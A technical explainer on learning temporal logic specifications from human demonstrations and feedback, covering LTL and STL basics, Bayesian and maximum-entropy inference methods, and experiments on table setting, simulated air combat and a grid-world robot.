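# Inferring temporal logic specifications from human demonstrations and feedback

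## Temporal logic and the problem of inferring a rule from behaviour

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about time, such as that a condition always holds, that an event eventually happens, or that one event comes before another. Engineers use its formulas as specifications, which are rules that separate acceptable executions of a task from unacceptable ones. In specification inference, a learner starts from executions, or from what people say about them, and looks for a formula that explains them.

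The problem exists because people often know how a task should be done but cannot write it down formally. Someone who lays a dinner table may know that the large plate goes down before the bowl, and that hands stay clear of the centrepiece, without knowing any formal logic. Even specialists find writing specifications tedious and error-prone, according to Neider and Roy (2025) in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning formulas. They treat the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck for formal methods. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) list structured English, graphical interfaces and translation by large language models as aids for stating a rule directly. The alternative they give is to learn the rule from examples of good, and possibly bad, behaviour.

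A learner that recovers the rule, instead of just copying the demonstrator's movements, can judge its own attempts and try ways of doing the task that nobody showed it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, compare this to a friend who watches someone play a quest-based video game and understands what completes a mission well before being able to complete one. Engineers can also feed the formula to software that builds controllers with guarantees, or use it to monitor a system while it runs.

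### Traces and formulas

The smallest unit is the atomic proposition, a basic statement that is true or false at each time step, such as "the plate is in place". A labelling function takes the raw state of the world (positions, angles, sensor readings) and returns the set of propositions that hold in it. Applying this function at every step turns an execution into a trace. With two propositions, *plate* and *bowl*, a person who puts down the plate and then the bowl produces the trace

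{}, {plate}, {plate, bowl}.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not", and a few temporal operators. A formula is true or false at a particular step, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. For any formulas φ and ψ:

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one, counting from the present.
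- F φ ("eventually") is true at a step if φ is true then or at some later step. It abbreviates "true U φ".
- G φ ("always") is true at a step if φ is true then and at every later step. It abbreviates "not F not φ".

The table works through three formulas on the dinner trace, step by step.

| | Step 0: {} | Step 1: {plate} | Step 2: {plate, bowl} |
|---|---|---|---|
| F bowl | true | true | true |
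| (not bowl) U plate | true | true | true |
| G plate | false | true | true |

Only the first column decides whether the trace satisfies a formula. F bowl is true there because the bowl arrives at step 2. The formula (not bowl) U plate is also true, because the plate first appears at step 1 and there is no bowl at step 0, the only earlier step. G plate is false because the plate is missing at step 0, although the formula is true from step 1 onwards.

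The until formula is the usual way to write "plate before bowl", but it differs from the English phrase in two ways. It is true of a trace in which both objects arrive at the same step, and false of a trace in which nobody ever places the plate, even if nobody places the bowl either. Small slips like this are easy to make. In an example about a mobile robot, Tumova and colleagues write "not G epoxy" for the instruction to avoid an epoxy floor. The instruction needs "G not epoxy", because by the definitions above "not G epoxy" is true if the robot spends even a single step off the epoxy.

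Logicians first interpreted LTL over infinite traces. The finite-trace version, LTLf, suits tasks that end. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits it to De Giacomo and Vardi in 2013, and *Time to Reason* (2026) names planning and process mining as areas where finite traces are the more natural model. Formulas can change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F charging means that a robot keeps returning to its charger forever. On a finite trace, it means only that the robot is charging at the last step, because F charging must be true there and no later step can make it true. X φ is false at the last step for any φ, because there is no next step.

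### Signals and robustness

Many rules involve quantities, such as a minimum distance or a deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, replaces propositions with numerical thresholds on real-valued signals and attaches time intervals to the temporal operators. The robustness of an STL formula measures by how much a signal satisfies the formula (positive values) or violates it (negative values). For a threshold, robustness is the margin by which the signal clears it. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the minimum over its interval, and F takes the maximum.

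Suppose a robot must stay within 10 metres of a wifi router for two minutes, and someone measures its distance at minutes 0, 1 and 2. The margin at each minute is 10 minus the distance, and the robustness of "always within 10 metres" is the smallest margin. Distances of 4, 7 and 9 metres leave margins of 6, 3 and 1, so the robustness is 1. On a second run, the distances are 4, 12 and 9 metres and the margins are 6, −2 and 1, so the robustness is −2.

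Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, highlight two properties of this number. If it is not zero, its sign matches the true-or-false verdict. If a signal satisfies a formula with robustness k, every signal that stays less than k away from it at all times also satisfies the formula. On the first run, therefore, measurement errors of less than a metre could not have changed the verdict.

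### Agents, people and evidence

Most work on demonstrations models the task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The standard version also has a reward function, which scores states or actions. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) leaves out the reward function and adds atomic propositions and a labelling function.

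Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the older way to learn a goal from behaviour in such a process. It assumes that the demonstrator approximately maximises an unknown reward, traditionally the sum of rewards for the states visited, and infers a reward function that makes the observed behaviour look close to optimal. Specification inference starts from much the same data but returns a formula instead of a numerical reward function, and both kinds of output have advantages.

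People can supply evidence about a rule in several forms. A demonstration is a trace that someone produced while trying to do the task, so the learner can treat it as probably acceptable. With an accept or reject label, a person judges a trace from any source. A preference ranks one trace above another without establishing whether either is acceptable. In a correction, the person changes an attempt, for instance by moving the bowl to after the plate, which gives the learner a faulty trace and a repaired one that differ in a single respect. In a membership query, the learner chooses a trace and asks whether it is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) belongs to this last line of work, where the learner has to pick questions whose answers will distinguish between candidate formulas.

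Some learners handle evidence as a hard constraint: find a small formula that is true of every accepted trace and false of every rejected one. Others weigh formulas by probability, using Bayes' rule. For a formula φ and evidence D,

P(φ | D) = P(φ) × P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) × P(D | φ′),

where the sum runs over all the formulas φ′ under consideration. P(φ) is the prior, the probability of the formula before the evidence. P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if φ is the rule. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the formula once the evidence is in.

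The dinner trace satisfies both "F bowl" and "F bowl and (not bowl) U plate". If their priors are 0.8 and 0.2, and a person following the second, stricter rule would produce this trace twice as often as a person following the first, the posterior of the stricter rule is 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or one third. After three independent demonstrations of the same kind, it is two thirds. The answer has to depend heavily on the prior and the assumed likelihood, because many formulas fit the same traces. Two propositions over three steps already allow 64 traces, and there are 2⁶⁴ ways to divide those into traces that satisfy a rule and traces that violate it.

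### From program verification to demonstrations

Temporal logic entered computer science as a tool for proving programs correct. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, considered software such as operating systems, which are not normally meant to halt, so correctness cannot mean returning the right output at the end. He reduced correctness to two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout execution, for example that two programs are never in their critical sections at once. Eventuality means that one situation will lead to another, for example that the system will grant every request. He wrote these with the operators G and F, which he adapted from an existing logic of tenses, so the second example becomes G (request implies F grant). Pnueli remarked that his general model also covered programs that drive robots, though all his examples came from programming.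 He set aside questions of exact timing, such as whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, which the intervals of STL can express.

Proof methods of this kind need a specification to prove, and programmers were reluctant to write them. In 2002, *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus) proposed extracting them from running programs. Its tool recorded a program's calls to a library and summarised the frequent patterns as a state machine. For network sockets, the pattern is to create a socket, bind it, listen, accept connections, read and write, and close. In the paper's example program, a return statement mistakenly leaves the socket open. The tool can cope with such bugs because it discards rare transitions, on the principle that "common behavior is often correct behavior". This assumption is reasonable for software that has passed some tests, but less reliable for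 a handful of human demonstrations, where a habit can be common without being required.

Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications*, screened more than 3,000 papers and kept 110 on hardware and software. The first relevant papers date from the early 2000s. Some tools use templates. Texada (2015), for example, takes a formula with blanks and returns every way of filling them that the logs support. Other tools search over whole formulas, and *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) reports that tools for plain LTL now handle thousands of traces.

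Engineers who work with physical systems had the same need. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2013), Jin, Donzé and colleagues observed that the requirements for industrial control software are often imprecise, still changing or unknown. Their algorithm takes an STL template from the user and finds values for its thresholds and time bounds. The survey by Bartocci and colleagues covers 15 such procedures, the earliest from 2011. Several also learn the structure of the formula.

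Around 2017 and 2018, several groups turned to demonstrations by people and other purposeful agents, aiming to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do rather than what a system regularly does. Kasenberg and Scheutz pointed out that the earlier miners dealt with deterministic program traces, whereas a demonstrator's actions can fail, so a trace may reflect bad luck as well as intent. They therefore looked for short formulas that explain the demonstrations better than they explain random behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, modelled a teacher who tries to satisfy an unknown specification and succeeds with some probability. Shah and colleagues published the first version of their Bayesian method in 2018.

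### What the methods take as given

Nearly all of these methods assume that somebody has already chosen the propositions and written the function that detects them. Shah and colleagues, who state this assumption explicitly, defined one proposition for each object on their dinner table, true when motion capture puts the object within set tolerances of its proper place, and another that turns false when a wrist comes too close to the centrepiece. Choosing the propositions in advance makes learning far easier, because the difficulty then depends on the number of propositions and not on the amount of raw position data. It also limits what the learner can find. If no proposition represents whether the fork is clean, no formula can require a clean fork, however many demonstrations people give.

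A few methods relax the assumption. Some signal miners infer the thresholds along with the formula, and *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) describes a miner that discovers functions over data and then uses them in temporal specifications.

Detection can also go wrong. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) write in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* that earlier work on noise mostly dealt with wrong labels and assumed that the traces were intact. They treat each recorded trace as a group of traces that might really have occurred, made up of all those that differ from the record in at most k true-or-false values. The dinner trace has six such values, so allowing one error gives a group of seven. One of the seven has a bowl on the table at step 0, before any plate, which violates (not bowl) U plate, so a single misread sensor value can turn a correct demonstration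 into a counterexample. Fahim and colleagues look for the smallest formula that fits at least one trace from each group, with some tolerance for groups it misclassifies. On uncertain traces, their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing learners did.

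## Bayesian inference from people setting a dinner table

Once the propositions are defined, a learner still has to choose among the many formulas that fit the same traces. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to this choice, treating every demonstration as acceptable. They called the method Bayesian specification inference. In their 2023 journal version, Shah and colleagues added rejected examples and a test on simulated air combat. The method produces a posterior distribution over formulas, and a planner can use the whole distribution or only the most probable formula.

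### A template with three kinds of rule

The learner considers only formulas of one shape, a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause follows one of three patterns, which Shah and colleagues adapted from a 1999 catalogue of common software specifications:

- An always-rule has the form G τ. On the dinner table, "G clear" requires the person's wrists to stay away from the centrepiece throughout.
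- An eventually-rule has the form π → F ω, where the arrow means "if ... then". If condition π holds at the start, the person must complete subtask ω at some point. For example, if the menu includes soup, the bowl must eventually be in place.
- An ordering rule has the form π → ((not ω₂) U ω₁). If the condition for the first subtask holds, the second subtask must wait until the first is complete.

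The user supplies the candidate propositions for each pattern, and the learner infers which clauses belong in the formula. The dinner table has one candidate always-rule and eight pieces to place. That gives 2 choices for the always-rule, 2⁸ = 256 for the eventually-rules, and 394,353 ways to sort the eight pieces into separate ordered chains. Multiplying these gives about 200 million possible formulas.

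This template covers only a small part of LTL. It cannot express that either the glass or the mug will do. It also cannot express that every request for water needs a response, because its conditions apply only at the start. Such limits only sometimes matter. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared three templates, different from the one above, on demonstrations from a human study. Loosening the original template left the inferred rules exactly the same. Tightening it changed them, and the new rules overlapped with the old ones by 0.76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

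### Priors as sampling procedures

Shah and colleagues define the prior through a procedure that generates formulas at random, because 200 million formulas are too many to assign probabilities by hand. A formula's prior probability is the chance that the procedure produces it. For always-rules and eventually-rules, the procedure includes each possible clause independently with probability 0.8.

Ordering rules need more care, because independent coin flips could put the plate before the bowl and the bowl before the plate. The procedure therefore samples a graph without cycles and adds a rule for every pair in which one subtask precedes the other, directly or through others. A chain of large plate, small plate and bowl yields three ordering rules. There are three ways to sample the graph:

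- **One linear chain.** Shuffle the subtasks and require exactly that order.
- **Sets of chains.** Shuffle the subtasks and go through the list, starting a new chain after each one with probability 0.3. Order matters within a chain but not between chains.
- **A forest.** Shuffle the subtasks and insert them one at a time. Each either starts a new tree or joins an existing one. The chance of joining a tree is proportional to its size, and the chance of starting a new one is proportional to a constant, set to 5. A subtask that joins a tree goes below the root, where the same choice repeats. Every subtask must precede everything beneath it, while separate branches can proceed in any order.

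The table gives the prior probabilities that follow from these settings for three possible orderings of five subtasks.

| Ordering | One chain | Sets of chains | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering rules | 0 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 1, 3, 5 in that order; 2 and 4 free | 0 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in that order | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 1 in 100 million |

The single-chain prior gives zero probability to any task with some freedom of order, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Sets of chains allow partial freedom but not branching. A forest can represent branching, such as a task where the plate must be placed before both the fork and the knife, which can then be placed in either order.

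By these figures, the forest prior strongly favours few ordering rules. Shah and colleagues describe it as leaning towards longer chains, and in their experiments it did return more ordering rules than the sets-of-chains prior. The published settings do not account for this result. Users also have to choose one of the three priors before they know what kind of task they have. A reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) asked why the three could not be combined into a single prior that samples from each with probability one third.

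Many other learners, including that of Fahim and colleagues, favor short formulas. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, sets the negative logarithm of the prior equal to the size of the specification, so each extra unit of size divides the prior by about 2.7. (Its specifications are state machines that accept or reject traces, and it measures size by counting transitions.) The 0.8 coin instead favors longer formulas, because including an always-rule or eventually-rule multiplies the prior by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Most clauses are therefore likely to be present under this prior, and the learner needs evidence to drop one, whereas a learner with a length penalty adds a clause only when the evidence outweighs the penalty.

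### A likelihood that rewards restrictive formulas

When every example is acceptable, the formula "true" fits all of them, and so does any other formula that is loose enough. To learn a more informative formula, the learner needs a reason to prefer strict formulas to loose ones. Shah and colleagues take this reason from psychology. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers that satisfied a hidden rule and asked which other numbers up to 100 would satisfy it. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, people overwhelmingly chose multiples of ten, although "multiples of five" and "even numbers" fit just as well.

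The size principle explains this. If examples come at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule, each has probability 1/10 under "multiples of ten" and 1/20 under "multiples of five", because there are 10 of the first and 20 of the second. Four examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. If the rule were "multiples of five", it would be a coincidence that none of the four examples ended in 5.

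To apply this to traces directly, one would have to count how many traces satisfy each formula. Shah and colleagues count clauses instead. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible combinations of true and false clauses, and the formula is true in only one of them. If all combinations are equally likely, the formula accepts a fraction 1/2^N of outcomes. By the size principle, an accepted demonstration is then evidence for the formula in proportion to 2^N. For two formulas that the demonstration satisfies,

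P(trace | φ₁) / P(trace | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

Each extra satisfied clause doubles a formula's odds with every demonstration. Suppose one formula has 5 clauses, another has 3, and both fit 10 demonstrations. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the longer formula by 2² = 4, so all ten multiply them by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Even if the shorter formula's prior were a thousand times higher, the longer one would end up about a thousand times more probable.

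The effect on the dinner table is just as quick. The sets-of-chains prior makes "no ordering rules" about ten times more probable than the correct ordering of large plate, small plate and bowl. That ordering has three clauses, so each demonstration favours it by 8 to 1, and two are enough to outweigh the prior.

A demonstration that violates the formula gets a small fixed weight, set by a parameter ε, instead of 2^N. Because this weight is positive, a single mistake by a demonstrator cannot rule out the correct formula. Shah and colleagues chose ε so that one violation would cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations.

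They compare this with a likelihood that ignores complexity, which is 1 − ε if the demonstration satisfies the formula and ε if not. With this likelihood, the 5-clause and 3-clause formulas score the same after 10 demonstrations or 10,000, and only the prior separates them. Tenenbaum had tested the same idea on the number game. A model that ignored size explained 74% of the variation in people's judgements, against 91% for the full model, and failed to reproduce how people's guesses sharpened after several examples.

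Shah and colleagues call their clause-counting likelihood a proxy. Calculating the actual probability that a person would produce a particular trace would require models of how the world responds to actions and how the person chooses them, and the method has neither. The likelihood also assumes that clauses are independent and that each is as likely to hold as not, which is false for a strict order over eight pieces. Such an order has 28 ordering clauses, so under this assumption random behaviour would satisfy it once in 2²⁸, or about 270 million, attempts. But eight pieces can be ordered in only 40,320 ways, so someone who placed them all in a random order would get it right once in that many attempts.

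Redundant clauses cause another distortion. The formula "(not bowl) U plate" already requires the plate to arrive, so adding "F plate" does not change which traces it accepts, but the addition still doubles the likelihood with every demonstration. Two formulas with the same meaning can therefore have very different posteriors.

Shah and colleagues show that the proxy agrees with the more principled maximum entropy likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues if the demonstrator nearly always succeeds and random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time.

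### Learning from rejected examples

The journal version extends the same counting to traces that a person has labelled unacceptable. Of the 2^N combinations of clause values, all but one violate the formula. A rejected trace that does violate it therefore counts in proportion to

2^N / (2^N − 1),

which is 8/7 for three clauses and 32/31 for five. The shorter formula now has a slight advantage, because it rejects a smaller share of outcomes and so was less likely to reject this one by chance. The advantage is tiny, however. Ten rejected traces favour the 3-clause formula over the 5-clause one by less than 3 to 1, while ten accepted traces favour the 5-clause formula by a million to one.

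Rejected traces mainly affect formulas that wrongly accept them, which receive the penalty weight ε. If the learner has missed the rule about the centrepiece, one rejected trace that breaks only that rule, because somebody's sleeve passes over the centrepiece, is strong evidence against every formula without the rule.

### Searching for probable formulas

Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all formulas, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of millions of them. The method avoids the sum by sampling. It starts from one formula, proposes another and compares their posteriors, and the sum cancels out in the comparison. The sampler moves to the new formula if it is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new formula's posterior divided by the current one's. Over a long run, the share of time the sampler spends at each formula approximates that formula's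 posterior. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100.

If two subtasks, *a* and *b*, must both happen, the prior with sets of chains is 0.3 for no ordering, 0.35 for *a* before *b*, and 0.35 for *b* before *a*. Each demonstration that puts *a* first doubles the odds of the formula with *a* before *b* against the unordered formula. After two such demonstrations, the odds are 0.35 × 4 to 0.3, or nearly 5 to 1, and a sampler at the ordered formula would accept a move to the unordered one only about a fifth of the time. If the second demonstration instead puts *b* first, it violates the ordering rule, and the unordered formula becomes the most probable.

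The learner therefore needs only two demonstrations in the same order to infer that the order is probably compulsory, even though a person with no such rule in mind might easily use the same order twice.

### Simulated missions

The first tests used a simulated agent that moved around a two-dimensional plane, visited points of interest and avoided threats. The correct formula was known, so Shah and colleagues could measure similarity as the number of clauses shared by the inferred and correct formulas, divided by the number that appeared in either. They varied the ordering rules across three scenarios. In the first, the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order. In the second, it had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in order and could visit 2 and 4 at any time. The third had five points and no ordering rules. Threats appeared in new random places for each demonstration, and the agent did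 not have to visit a point that lay too close to one.

In the fixed-order scenario, the clause-counting likelihood came closer to the full specification than the likelihood that ignores complexity, and its posterior narrowed to fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated. The likelihood that ignores complexity left most of the probability on simple, uninformative formulas with high priors, and its posterior did not narrow.

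In the second scenario, ten demonstrations were enough to bring the correct formula into the top five, with either sets of chains or forests. In the third, ten were enough to make it the most probable formula. Shah and colleagues report that similarity to the correct formula exceeded 90% with more than ten demonstrations.

Inference with the forest prior did worse in the fixed-order scenario, where it failed to recover all the ordering rules even from 30 demonstrations. The sampler probably did not reach the best formula within its 10,000 samples. The prior itself is unlikely to be the cause, because each demonstration halves the likelihood of a formula that lacks one of the correct clauses, relative to the formula that includes it. After 30 demonstrations, that is a factor of about a billion, far more than the differences between the relevant priors.

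On a desktop computer, inference took an average of 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, which searches through STL formulas in order of length and needs rejected examples as well as accepted ones. With three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes but found none of the relevant rules, and with five or ten, it did not finish within 24 hours. The comparison is somewhat uneven because TempLogIn also has to discover numerical thresholds, whereas the Bayesian learner is given its propositions.

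One conference reviewer found these experiments suitable, while another called them far too simple to show the method's value. A third objected that the results came from single runs, even though different people would give different demonstrations.

### Seventy-one dinner tables

The second test used 71 demonstrations from six people, who set a table for four kinds of meal. The pieces were a large plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. Marks on the table showed where each belonged. The correct formula had 12 clauses: one requiring the wrists to stay away from the centrepiece, eight requiring each piece to be placed if the meal called for it, and three requiring the large plate, the small plate and the bowl to be placed in that order, since they were sometimes stacked.

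With sets of chains, the correct formula was among the five most probable in every case. With forests, the learner added ordering rules that nobody intended. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula required placing the fork before the spoon, although four of the demonstrations broke this rule.

A formula with all 12 correct clauses and one false one has a similarity of 12/13, or 92%. So a formula can match the headline result of "over 90% similarity" and still make a robot reject a correctly set table. Shah and colleagues class such additions as "extra" rather than incorrect, because a robot that follows them still behaves correctly. That is fair if the robot only has to set the table itself. But the extra rule does harm if the robot also has to judge how other people set the table, or work around someone who has already put down the spoon.

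It is unclear why the rule remained despite four violations. Each of the other 67 demonstrations doubled the rule's likelihood. But the published formula for ε depends on the largest possible number of clauses, which is 37 here. If ε is a penalty on the logarithm of the likelihood, as its form suggests, a single violation cancels about 148 doublings, so four should have eliminated the rule. As in the fixed-order scenario, the sampler may have missed the better formula, since the forest version has more than two billion formulas to search.

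Better search would not help if people were completely consistent. If all 71 demonstrations had put the fork first, the likelihood would have favoured the false rule by a factor of 2⁷¹. The size principle assumes that demonstrations are a random sample of acceptable behaviour, but people who repeat a task tend to repeat their habits too.

Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023), in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, tested how much this matters. Twenty participants with little experience of robotics used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot to four coloured diamonds while avoiding two obstacles. Each participant received one of four sets of ordering rules in plain English and gave 10 demonstrations under each of three conditions, 600 in all. The layout stayed the same in one condition and changed at random in another. In the third,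 a program designed each layout to challenge the learner's current belief about the rules. All three conditions used the Bayesian inference of Shah and colleagues.

All three conditions worked well when the rules fixed the whole order, because only one order was correct. When the rules left the order free, people facing the same layout gave very similar demonstrations, and the learner inferred ordering rules that did not exist. Random layouts helped, but the designed layouts did best, with low error within 10 demonstrations on every task.

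The design program looks for an order of visits that breaks the ordering rules with the most support so far, then places the diamonds in that order along a short path. Someone free to visit the diamonds in any order will probably take the short path and disprove the false rules. Someone who goes out of their way to visit red before blue gives much better evidence that the order matters. The method assumes that people prefer short routes, which is reasonable on a flat screen but less certain at a dinner table.

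### Air combat judged by a mission commander

In the third test, the correct formula was unknown. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft: eight escorts, eight to suppress air defences and two to strike a ground target. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had achieved three objectives: winning air superiority, destroying the target within a time window, and losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The learner received the commander's verdicts and propositions about events such as losses on each side, attacks on the strike aircraft and weapons release.

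Shah and colleagues trained on 18 exercises, tested on the other 6, and rotated until every exercise had been in a test set. They scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. They reported a weighted average of the F1 scores for "achieved" and "failed", where 1 is perfect. The neural networks in the comparison were LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, and a transformer, the design behind large language models.

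| Classifier | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Losses within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, sets of chains | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Bayesian, forests | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The transformer did better on two of the three objectives, by a clear margin on air superiority. The LSTMs learned only to predict the most common outcome. Shah and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959 for the Bayesian learner, but these measure how well its formulas fit the same 24 exercises it learned from, so they don't show how well it would judge a new one.

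The Bayesian learner compares better with the transformer when there are no failures to learn from. Shah and colleagues trained both on 80% of the successful exercises for each objective, then tested them on the remaining successes and all the failures. The transformer classified every exercise as a success, so it detected no failures. The Bayesian learner detected 63% of failures on air superiority, 100% on target destruction and 63% on losses. Its F1 scores were higher than the transformer's on the last two objectives (0.66 against 0.50, and 0.60 against 0.47). Its score was lower on air superiority (0.44 against 0.50), where it must have rejected some successes.

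Unlike the networks, the learner also produces formulas that a person can inspect. The formula for air superiority was a sensible account of the objective. It required friendly losses to stay below 25%, forbade any attack on the strike aircraft, and required friendly forces to shoot down half of the enemy aircraft before the strike aircraft released their last weapons. The formula for destroying the target required hitting it, but also required friendly forces to shoot down every enemy aircraft, which Shah and colleagues considered unnecessary.

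The objective on losses is the most revealing, because the learner could have expressed it correctly with the single clause that friendly losses always stay within 25%. The learner included that clause, but it also required that nobody fire on the strike aircraft, that those aircraft eventually release their weapons, and that the enemy lose 75% of its fighters. None of these additions concerns how many friendly aircraft survive. Shah and colleagues attribute the weapons and enemy-loss clauses to how often those events accompanied success. The prior favours including clauses and the likelihood doubles for each one that fits, so both favour turning such regularities into requirements.

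## Maximum entropy inference from demonstrations in a grid world

Counting clauses gives only a rough measure of how strict a rule is. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measured strictness directly by calculating each rule's random satisfaction probability, the chance that an agent choosing its actions at random satisfies the rule. This probability depends on the world as well as the formula. For example, a random agent is more likely to avoid lava on a map with one lava tile in a far corner than on a map full of lava.

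Their example is a robot that moves one tile at a time across a coloured grid. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and the robot can dry off on brown tiles. The task has three parts:

- F yellow: the robot must recharge.
- G not red: it must avoid lava.
- G (blue → (((not yellow) U brown) or G not yellow)): if it gets wet, it must dry off before recharging.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the third part with past-time operators ("once", "since"), but the rule is the same. It requires memory because a yellow tile is acceptable only if the robot is dry. All the work described below uses the same task, with small changes.

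### A likelihood from two probabilities

Let p be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies a formula φ, and let q be the formula's random satisfaction probability. Thousands of traces may satisfy φ, so p alone does not determine how likely the demonstrator is to produce each one. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the probability distribution with the most entropy, a measure of uncertainty, among those that fit the known facts. Any other choice would add an assumption that the facts do not support.

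The known facts here are p and the way the world responds to actions. They give no reason to favour one successful trace over another, beyond how easily each comes about. The model therefore leaves the successful traces in the same proportions as under random action, and does the same for the failures. It only rescales the two groups so that the successes add up to p. Under random action they add up to q, so each successful trace is p/q times as probable as before:

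P(trace | φ) = P(trace | random action) × p/q, if the trace satisfies φ,

P(trace | φ) = P(trace | random action) × (1 − p)/(1 − q), if it violates φ.

The first factor is the same for every formula, so it cancels when the learner compares them.

Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy both a strict rule and a loose one, and the demonstrator always succeeds. Random action satisfies the strict rule 1% of the time and the loose rule 50% of the time. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the likelihood by 100 under the strict rule and by 2 under the loose one, which favours the strict rule by 50 to 1. Five demonstrations favour it by 50⁵ to 1, or about 312 million to 1.

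The model also tolerates mistakes. If only four of the five demonstrations satisfy the strict rule and p is 0.8, the ratio of its likelihood to that of random action is 80⁴ × 0.2/0.99, or about 8.3 million. The ratio for the loose rule, which all five satisfy, is only 2⁵ = 32, so the strict rule's likelihood is still about 260,000 times higher.

In practice nobody knows p, so the researchers estimate it as the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula. With m demonstrations, the logarithm of the likelihood is then, apart from a constant,

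m × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The expression in brackets is the information gain, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. It is zero when the demonstrator satisfies the formula exactly as often as a random agent would. It also gives a formula and its negation the same score, so demonstrations that consistently avoid lava would support "touch lava" as strongly as "avoid lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent would.

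Unlike clause counting, this score is the same for any two formulas with the same meaning, because redundant clauses leave q unchanged. To use it, however, the learner needs a model of how actions affect the world.

In the doctoral thesis *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) warns that using the likelihood alone will overfit. If two formulas fit the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one has the smaller q and always scores higher. If any formula were allowed, the best specification would accept only the demonstrated traces. The original method has no prior that favours simple formulas, so only the choice of candidates prevents this.

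### Checking the strictest formulas first

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a formula is quick, but computing q is a hard counting problem. The search therefore tries to compute q for as few formulas as possible.

If φ implies ψ, every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so φ's q is no larger than ψ's. When both formulas accept the same demonstrations, they have the same p, and φ scores at least as well as ψ. The learner can then skip ψ without computing its q.

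The researchers arrange the candidates in a graph, with "false", which no trace satisfies, at one end and "true", which every trace satisfies, at the other. Arrows lead from each formula to the slightly looser ones that it implies. The algorithm starts at "false" and follows the arrows. At each formula it counts the satisfying demonstrations. If the count is the same as for one of the stricter formulas immediately before it, the algorithm moves on without scoring the formula. Otherwise it computes q and the score, and stores the best formula so far. For example, if all the demonstrations satisfy "recharge and avoid lava", it does not compute q for "recharge".

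In the experiment, the robot started with the rules that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and had to infer the rule about drying off from five demonstrations. A small grammar over the four colours generated 930 candidates, including odd ones, such as a rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava. The search found exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. It computed q for only 172 candidates, at an average of 0.4 seconds each, which made it about 5.5 times faster than checking all 930. The algorithm takes the graph of implications as an input. The researchers built theirs with a logic solver and can reuse it on any map with the same four colours.

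Because the result is a formula, the robot could add it to its existing task with "and". The researchers contrast this with a learned reward that leads the robot into lava after a small change to the map. However, the experiment covered only one task on one map, and the candidate formulas included the correct one.

### Why chance events need a causal model

The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole traces, and a trace depends on luck as well as the demonstrator's choices. When the model makes successful traces more probable, it also makes the lucky outcomes in them more probable.

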